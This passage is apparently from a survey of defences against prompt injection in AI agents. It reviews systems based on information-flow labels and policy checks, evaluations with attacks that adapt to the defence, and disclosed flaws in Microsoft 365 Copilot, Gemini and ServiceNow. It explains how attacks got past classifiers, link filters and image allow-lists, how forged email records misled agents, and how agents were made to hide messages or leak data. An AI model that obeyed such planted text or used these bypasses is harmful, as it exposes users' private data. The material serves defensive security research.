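FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues proposed, lets the model plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. Text that combines several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the pieces may read it. For example, if a user and their doctor may read a referral letter, and the user and their insurer may read a policy document, only the user may read a summary of both.

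FIDES applies two rules before a tool call, separately or together:

- An action with consequences goes ahead only if the call is trusted.
- A call that sends data goes ahead only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the set of permitted readers.

The confidentiality rule alone would not prevent an injection, but it would limit the damage, since a misled agent could send data only to people already allowed to read it. Developers can also set different requirements for each argument, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its body to include text from the web.

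To keep the planning model's context trusted, FIDES hides a field in a variable only when showing it would lower the context's label. The context may include an email's timestamp, for instance, but not its body. If the task requires information from the body, a quarantined model can read it and answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no to whether any of three emails requests a meeting. That answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for an instruction, so a developer may let the planning model act on it, although an attacker could still change a no to a yes.

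Costa and colleagues measured the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES averaged 50%, 8 points above an ordinary agent with rules but far below one without them. Its advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables better. Travel was the exception with GPT-4o. The rules didn't lower the ordinary agent's score there because many travel tools are allowed to run after the agent reads untrusted text.

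The rules stopped every attack, but 21 attacks succeeded when Costa and colleagues switched the rules off and left the rest of FIDES in place, so hiding variables wasn't enough by itself. The perfect result also depends on two choices by the researchers that favoured FIDES. They reviewed the successes that AgentDojo reported and discounted several, including attacks that changed only the agent's text. They also marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels could not miss an attack, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

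### Progent's rules on each call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead places a check between an existing agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to a user named alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The agent receives an explanation of why a call was blocked, so it can try another way to finish the task.

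An LLM writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, makes the comparison, so the wording of an email doesn't affect it.

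Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The agent then finds that the list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on Slack. Reading the inbox and posting to Slack require new permissions, which need approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the LLM that writes the rules, permission to send email would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

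With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the share of tasks completed. The initial policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically, so a misled LLM could have added any permission. The 1.0% result therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and doesn't test the guarantee.

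Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They also devised an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the model would add it to the policy. They ran the whole test three times and averaged the attack success rates:

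| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average. This is encouraging because twelve other published defences did badly against attackers who adapted. But the attack was a single hand-written template, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They used only eight user tasks per setting. The small model ignored every attack in the workspace setting even without a defence, and excluding that setting raises the averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

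The retest also found much greater drawbacks than the original. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model may write worse rules than GPT-4o. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

### Guard agents that judge actions

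Some designs check actions with a model, which can apply rules that are hard to express as conditions on a tool call's arguments. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines a model with ordinary code. A developer supplies safety requirements in plain language, for example that administrative staff may not see diagnoses. GuardAgent's LLM reads these requirements along with the protected agent's input and action log, and retrieves similar past cases from memory. It writes a plan, then a program that checks the requirements. GuardAgent runs the program and blocks the action if the check fails.

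GuardAgent correctly judged over 98% of the 316 examples in a test of access to hospital databases by three staff roles. It scored over 83% on a test of six rules for web agents, such as requiring a driving licence to rent a car. Both tests pair ordinary requests with users who may or may not have permission, so they don't measure how well GuardAgent works when the record of actions contains planted text. The check runs as code, which makes its result repeatable, but the LLM that writes the code may get it wrong after reading an attacker's text.

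Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, addressed attacks that spread over many steps, each harmless on its own. Their system, ShadowMem, has a memory manager that keeps short notes on anything relevant to security, and a judge that reads those notes before each action:

*m*ₜ = *M*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁), decisionₜ = *J*(*a*ₜ | *m*ₜ).

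At each step, the manager updates the notes with the latest exchange, and the judge approves or rejects the proposed action. The judge doesn't reread the whole history, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square.

With a four-billion-parameter model in both roles, ShadowMem reduced the success rate of one multi-step attack by malicious users from 100% to 8.3%. The rate for persistent indirect injection fell to zero, and the agent completed 73% of harmless tasks, about as many as without the defence. The attackers could watch the agent and adapt, but the threat model assumes they have no access to the defence. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the notes provide only partial isolation, because the agent's behaviour can influence them. A fixed rule on recipients doesn't have this weakness but may miss a harmful sequence of permitted calls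 that ShadowMem would catch, so an agent could use both.

### Wrong rules and wrong labels

A monitor will enforce a rule even if the rule is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent. People make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and automatic updates may loosen the rules when a tool result contains an attack. Progent addresses this by requiring approval, but protection then depends on the approver's judgement. A user who has seen several reasonable requests from the clinic assistant may also approve a request to send the insurance document.

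The labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL and FIDES label the user's whole message as trusted, including any email pasted into it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so untrusted data could be treated as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. They consider label assignment under-specified in every system they surveyed. *SPA* identifies tool descriptions as another doubtful source. The planning model reads these before it does anything else, and a malicious description can lead it to choose a compromised tool.

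### When the next step depends on untrusted text

CaMeL's fixed program suits tasks whose steps are already determined by the user's request, but not a request to read an email and follow whatever instructions it contains. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as requiring the agent to look at data before choosing its next step, compared with 5% of its workspace tasks. Several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked many of these, as its designers intended.

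A program can include branches for the outcomes the user expects. The clinic assistant's program might accept an appointment if the clinic offers one this week and otherwise cancel the referral. An attacker who forges the clinic's reply can then choose between accepting and cancelling, but can't add a third action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering and acknowledges that its own system permits it.

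Developers can have the agent ask the user to confirm any step that depends on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues object that an attacker could then try to deceive the user, and they call tasks with such steps the deepest open problem in this area.

### Side channels

Labels follow data when the program copies it, but FIDES does not prevent information from leaking through the program's choices, such as which of several public pages the agent opens. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, called non-interference, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

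CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* identified another weakness in how the interpreter assigns labels, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* confirms that its extension of CaMeL inherits it. For example, a program might set a variable named *urgent* to "no" and change it to "yes" if an email mentions chemotherapy. If no email does, the line that changes the variable never runs, and *urgent* may keep its trusted label even though its value depends on what the emails said.

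In a comparison of seven systems, Narisetty and colleagues found that most control actions well but handle data theft and side channels poorly.

### Harm through permitted actions

Some attacks don't require a forbidden tool call. For example, a planted document can distort a summary, and neither CaMeL nor Progent tries to prevent that. Progent also excludes attacks that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options, because the user asked the agent to buy a product. Two such attacks were left out of its AgentDojo test.

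Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, described a more general version in July 2026. Agent data injection gives the agent no orders. It falsifies facts that the agent relies on, such as who sent an email or what an earlier tool call returned. Let *I* be the instructions, *D*_T the trusted data, *D*_U the untrusted data and *D*_A the attacker's text, with ‖ for insertion. The attack succeeds if

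LLM(*I*, (*D*_T, *D*_U ‖ *D*_A)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*_T ‖ *D*_A, *D*_U)).

The attacker writes in an untrusted place, and the model responds almost as if the text were in a trusted one. In an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender supplies the body. An attacker can format part of the body to look like the record of another email from someone else. Ordinary software would still treat that text as part of the body, because it follows exact rules about where a record ends. A language model interprets punctuation loosely, so even an inexact imitation can work, and neutralising special characters, the usual defence, doesn't reliably help.

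In the clinic assistant example, the stranger's email might contain what looks like a second message, from the clinic, giving a new address for documents. If the user has asked the assistant to send the insurance document to the clinic, the assistant performs that task using the new address, which sends the document to the stranger.

Choi and colleagues tested 108 such attacks in AgentDojo on an agent running GPT-5.2. Only 0.2% of conventional injections succeeded against the same agent without added defences.

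| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 50.0% | not given |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL, no data policies | 25.0% | not given |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% | not given |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks because they contain no instructions. CaMeL without data policies is effectively the two-model design, and it failed because the quarantined model extracted false values. CaMeL's normal mode should have done better, but a bug removed the untrusted label from values the quarantined model extracted from tool results. Progent blocked an attack only when one of its rules happened to restrict the falsified argument.

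Strict mode also tracks information that passes through the program's choices. It stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent, a far larger loss than the drop from 84% to 77% in CaMeL's own evaluation. The two tests used different models, and Choi and colleagues extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls.

Adding random tags to field names takes fewer resources. The software attaches an unpredictable code to each real name, so attackers can't put the right code in a forged one. The tags failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list. For example, it would add up all the transactions in an account and include the forged entry in the total.

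The attack also worked on three released products, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, where a forged record of a code review led the agent to try to merge malicious code it had never examined. All three asked the user first, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged review and made the merge look safe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the findings. Choi told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any fix, and the outlet knew of no public report of the attack outside research.

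## Results against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence against static attacks. In a paper that appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

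### Twelve published defences

All the attacks followed the same cycle:

1. The attacker proposes a text.
2. The attacker runs it against the defended system and scores the outcome.
3. The attacker keeps the most promising texts.
4. The attacker uses them to write new ones, and the cycle repeats.

Nasr and colleagues carried out this cycle in four ways. In the search attack, one LLM rewrote the best earlier texts, guided by scores and comments from another. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model's weights changed as it learned what worked. It had 160 tries per task, five in each of 32 sessions. The team used a gradient attack, which chooses tokens using the target model's internals, against only one defence because such attacks are still unreliable on text. Finally, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, watching the agent's reasoning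 and tool calls as it responded.

The researchers did not try to minimise the computing power their attacks used. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | over 95% (search) |
| Prompting | Sandwich defence | over 95% (search) |
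| Prompting | RPO, against jailbreaks | 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% (search) |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Filter | ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor | over 90% each (search) |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% (search) |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel | every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
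| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence (search) |

Static attacks had made some of these defences look very strong. AgentDojo's saved attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and the sandwich defence, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. PISmith's 94.0% success rate against Meta-SecAlign came from a different attack on a different model, so the 96% is unlikely to be a fluke.

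The successful attacks exploited different weaknesses. One attack on the sandwich defence presented the malicious step as necessary to finish the user's task. The defence repeats the user's request, which doesn't help when the step appears to be part of that request. The attacks on trained models mostly imitated messages from the system. Those that passed the filters often read like routine office notes, so a filter that flagged them would also flag many genuine notes.

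MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON reports an injection, because the call probably came from the tool results. Some attacks happened to work only in the real run, which accounts for the 76%. Once the attacker had read about MELON, the search soon produced texts that were harmless when the agent was only summarising.

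The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test, and those tests differ in tasks and in what counts as success. All twelve defences depend on a model or classifier responding correctly to hostile text. None enforces rules on tool calls in ordinary software, as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent do. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or filters alone, but it doesn't show whether fixed rules resist attackers who adapt.

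People were the strongest attackers. On a subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the humans somewhat, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people succeeded. It is also already out of date, since GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than human testers had in OpenAI's 2026 comparison.

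### An attacker who sees only the result

The search attack could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker rarely can. In AutoDojo, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the attacker isn't told which defence is running and learns only how many times a planted text worked.

The text also has to work for more than one user. A stranger who posts a hotel review can't know what the people whose agents read it will have asked for. AutoDojo therefore scores a text *x* by

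*S*(*x*) = Σ_{*c* ∈ *C*} 1[the agent carries out the attacker's task in case *c*],

where *C* is a set of user requests that all lead the agent to read the same review. The score is simply the number of requests on which the attack succeeds. In each round, an LLM studies the five best texts so far, guesses what kind of defence is active and writes a new text. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best one it has generated.

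Even this limited attacker changed the results for an agent running GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The attack success rate on an undefended agent fell because the well-known wording already worked very well there, and Ma and colleagues require AutoDojo's text to differ from every attack it starts with.

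The success rate of adaptive attacks against PIGuard varies widely with the test conditions, so quoting any single figure would be misleading. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see the filter's score, 28.0% when the attacker could see only which attempts succeeded, and 4.6% under the same restriction when the agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 71% comes from a separate study with other differences, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole gap between 71% and 28.0%.

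Defences that restrict tool calls resisted adaptive attacks better. AutoDojo succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, no more often than the static attack, which agrees with the small retest by Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, because rewording an injection doesn't change the labels CaMeL attaches to it. Adapting the attack more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, probably because DRIFT also uses an LLM, which an attacker can mislead, to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task.

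The defences reduced the number of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack. CaMeL caused the largest drop of any defence on four of the five models. DRIFT lowered the share of completed tasks by 25 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent lowered it by at most 7. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed text that the agent needed.

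AutoDojo's success also depended on how much the user's request specified. With PIGuard in place, it succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of the few cases where the user had let a document determine the action. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (another system that checks where values come from), its success rate was at most 11% for every kind of request.

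### The Gray Swan competition

The security firm Gray Swan tested models on a much larger scale by inviting the public to attack them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, competing for a share of $40,000. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts.

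The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting a user's email mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged whether the reply showed any sign of the attack.

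Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of all attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting abandoned attempts. The results look worse by scenario, since participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the judge that checked the model's reply.

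Successes grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, even for the most resistant models. This suggests that participants had not run out of attacks that worked. However, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so part of the growth may come from people resubmitting successful attacks with small changes.

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones. Of the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs is therefore better off practising on the most resistant one available. Testers who use attacks collected from weak models can overestimate how safe a strong model is.

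Some attacks needed almost no adjustment. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such attacks exploit shared weaknesses in how different models follow instructions.

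Unlike the stranger emailing the clinic assistant, participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This is a slight overstatement, because the rates exclude harmful actions that the agent mentioned in its reply. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. In the replay, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

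### Google DeepMind's swarm

By autumn 2026, attacks saved from the Gray Swan arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the models had become safe or the attacks were just outdated, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from a group of cooperating agents and tried it on 100 new scenarios.

In one scenario, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the booking tool's reply and tries to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health tracker. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with essentially the right values.

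The swarm has eight teams of two agents. Each agent can test up to 20 texts on the target, for a maximum of 320 tries per scenario. The agents post notes for their teammates, read summaries of other teams' notes and look up the best texts found so far. Each team starts with a strategy, usually one that had worked against an older Gemini model. The search ends as soon as one text succeeds.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the targets resisted in these shares of scenarios:

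| Target model | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are open-weight models that do well on tests of general ability, so ability alone doesn't make a model resistant. The 66% for Gemini 4 Argon comes from 100 scenarios, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points. The study didn't include any GPT or Claude models.

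Kurakin and colleagues also varied the attacking model. Average resistance across the seven targets after 150 tries was 42.1% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 42.1% against 3.7 Flash, 38.7% against 3.8 Flash and 23.1% against Gemini 4 Argon. Resistance fell as the attacker became more capable, with most of the drop coming from Argon. When Argon was the target, it resisted all attacks from the three Flash models within 150 tries, and only attacks from another copy of Argon succeeded.

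The researchers suggest that models that are good at prompt injection also tend to be good at other kinds of hacking. They compared how well five models performed as attackers with the models' scores on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. Argon came first on both by a wide margin. Among the other four, the relationship is weak. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, yet they were almost equally effective as attackers.

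Learning from one scenario to the next had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when the swarm had no stored strategies, but in only 5% when the swarm could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios. A criminal who attacks many mailboxes would learn in the same way, so tests that reset the attacker after every scenario probably underestimate the danger.

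The study has two limitations that make the models look weaker than the products built on them. Google switched off the Gemini models' external defences, such as safety classifiers, so the results are for models without a security module. The attacker's goals were also harmless, and a model that records a false heart rate might still refuse to send an insurance document to a stranger. The researchers reply that an attacker can combine several harmless steps to cause harm, which is plausible, but they did not test such combinations.

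In a smaller experiment, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, this time with malicious goals and Google's outside defences switched on. A version of the swarm running GLM-5.3 succeeded in six scenarios (7.5%) within 25 tries. With harmless goals, no outside defences and 150 tries, the same attacking model had beaten the same target in about 89% of scenarios. Because the goals, defences and number of tries all changed at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but it does show that Gemini 3.6 Flash's 1% resistance is a poor guide to the risk in a finished product.

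### What repetition adds

An attacker who never adapts can still improve the odds of success by trying again. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at one hundred.

These figures appear to come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers agents that use tools, but secondary sources disagree. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark, while VentureBeat lists the 4.7% as a result for coding, and Narisetty and colleagues describe the figures in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model supports The Decoder. Agent Red Teaming is the only injection test in the card with results for one, ten and one hundred attempts. The card's coding test gives different figures, with 0.3% or 0.7% at one attempt, depending on the reasoning mode,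 and 10.0% or 17.5% at 200.

The card reports this benchmark twice, once for indirect injections alone and once with direct injections and jailbreaks added. Anthropic's launch chart, as Willison described it, is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", so the 4.7% may come from the wider set. If it does, the figures overstate how often a planted email would work, because success rates rose when Gray Swan added the direct attacks.

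The rate at one hundred attempts is far below the 99% that equal, independent chances would give, because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that Opus 4.5 never fails in 37% of them and fails in 7.4% of attempts in each of the others. The expected rates are then:

- at one attempt, 0.63 × 7.4% = 4.7%;
- at ten attempts, 0.63 × (1 − 0.926^10) = 33.8%;
- at one hundred attempts, 0.63 × (1 − 0.926^100) = 63.0%.

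This simple model fits all three figures almost exactly. It implies that attackers had broken nearly every vulnerable scenario by the hundredth attempt and would gain little from more. But the data can't distinguish a scenario that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 attempts, and that difference matters when an attacker emails thousands of people.

The attempts came from a set of strong attacks that Gray Swan had chosen because they worked on several models, but nobody had adapted them to Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that determined attackers who can adapt their attacks to the model will probably succeed more often.

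The card's adaptive coding test unexpectedly produced much lower rates. It used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, and the rate reached only 17.5% even with 200 attempts. The scenarios and goals were different, so this doesn't mean that adapting made the attacks worse, but a test described as "adaptive" in a report isn't necessarily demanding.

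Shade also attacked agents that operate a computer. Against Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, it succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, and in 14.3% once Anthropic added its safeguards. Against the older Sonnet 4.5, its success rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with the safeguards. All four percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had only 14 scenarios, and the increase for Sonnet 4.5 would be a difference of one scenario.

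Newer models do better, but results still depend heavily on the test. In figures that Schneier quoted in July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.05%, measured on direct injections by GPT-Red.

### What a fair test should report

The four studies differ in almost every condition that affects the success rate:

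| Study | Systems attacked | What the attacker could see | Budget | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Twelve defences | Outputs, and the filters' scores | 160 tries per task (reinforcement learning) | Varied with the defence |
| Ma and colleagues | Ten defences on five models | Number of successes | Six rounds | Malicious tool calls |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | The conversation and the agent's response | Three weeks, open to the public | Harmful action, usually concealed |
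| Kurakin and colleagues | Seven models | Score and response, usually without the reasoning | 320 tries per scenario | Harmless tool call |

A tester should first state what the attacker knew, because this can change the results. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the defence and 95% when it did. When an attacking swarm running Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the reasoning of a target running the same model, the target's resistance fell from 73% to 61%. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence, since a defence that depends on secrecy will fail once someone describes it.

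A report should state the attacker's budget as a number of attempts and specify the unit. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 87% to 66% when the swarm had roughly twice as many tries. The report should also give the share of scenarios broken alongside the share of attempts that succeeded, and state how strong the attacking model was and whether the attacker could carry lessons from one scenario to another. For example, SecOPD's 9% against PISmith is a result for one trained attacker with ten tries.

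The attacker's goal determines what the figure measures, so the scoring has to match that goal. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because models used as judges can also be fooled. The output filter's record of no leaks over thousands of attacks was partly due to a scoring rule that looked for the same strings as the filter.

Testers should list every defence that was switched on, including those in the provider's service, so that readers can tell whether a result describes a model, a filter or the whole agent. Testing each part alone shows which one stops the attacks, but only a test of the complete agent shows what an attacker would face.

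The report should give the share of legitimate tasks completed with and without an attack, because a defence such as PIGuard can block legitimate tasks along with the attacks.

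## Attacks and measured protection in deployed products

Microsoft, Google and ServiceNow have had to respond to attacks on assistants that their customers were already using. Outside researchers found the four weaknesses described here. In each case, the attack either bypassed a safeguard or sent data out through a route that had none.

### Four disclosed weaknesses

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers an employee's questions using their emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions, putting other retrieved data into the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested that address automatically.

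EchoLeak got past three checks. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because its wording seemed to address a human reader. The filter that removed outside links did not recognise one way of writing them. The page could load images only from listed sites, but the list included a Microsoft service that would forward the request to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

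Reprompt, an attack that the security firm Varonis disclosed in January 2026, affected the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. Copilot accepted prompts embedded in links, so a user who clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing an attacker's prompt could run that prompt in their own logged-in session. This could expose the user's location, recently opened files and earlier conversations. Copilot checked only the first web request for private data, so repeating the request bypassed the check. The attacker's server then sent further instructions in its replies, which a check of the original prompt would miss. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect the business version. The standard threat model treats the user's message as trusted, but in this attack the message came from the attacker.

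Also in January 2026, Miggo Security showed how a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini reveal a user's private meetings. The attacker hid instructions in the invitation's description. When the user asked about the day's schedule, Gemini read the invitation, wrote a summary of the private meetings into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many workplaces the attacker could read the new event. Google had already named calendar invites as a possible carrier of malicious instructions when it described Gemini's layered defences, and it used a separate model to detect such instructions. That model missed the text, which resembled a request a user might make. Google confirmed the finding and added protections.

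ServiceNow sells software for handling support requests and other office work. By default, its agents could discover one another and pass on tasks. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni showed that a user with few permissions could plant text in a record and wait for an agent working for a more privileged colleague to read it. That agent could then pass a task to a more powerful one, which would copy confidential records or email them out. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation, so customers had to separate the agents or require human supervision themselves.

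Limiting the agents' actions could have contained at least three of these attacks even after the model had been misled. Gemini did not need to create an event to answer a question about the schedule, and an agent summarising a support ticket does not need access to another agent that can export records. Such limits can still fail, however. Microsoft restricted where images could come from, but EchoLeak bypassed the restriction through one permitted address.

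### Attacks outside research

All four cases were demonstrations, and none of the disclosures reported an actual theft. This is weak evidence that no thefts happened, because the user sees a normal answer in most of these attacks, and a company that doesn't log what its agents read would have trouble tracing a leak back to an email.

In April 2026, Google's security researchers searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions. Most were harmless or commercial: pranks, requests that AI tools stay away, and text meant to make a chatbot recommend the site. A small share tried to steal data or destroy files. These attempts were crude, but they became more common over the months Google examined.

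This kind of search counts planted texts, but it can't show whether any agent obeyed one. A crawler of public pages also misses attacks delivered through private channels, such as the EchoLeak email, the Gemini invitation and the ServiceNow record. An attacker who wants one company's documents has little reason to publish the attack on the open web.

The Cybernews experiment showed that thieves exploit leaks from AI systems, but those leaks did not involve prompt injection. The evidence so far establishes that prompt injection works on real products and that some people are trying it, but not how often it succeeds.

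### How OpenAI hardens Atlas

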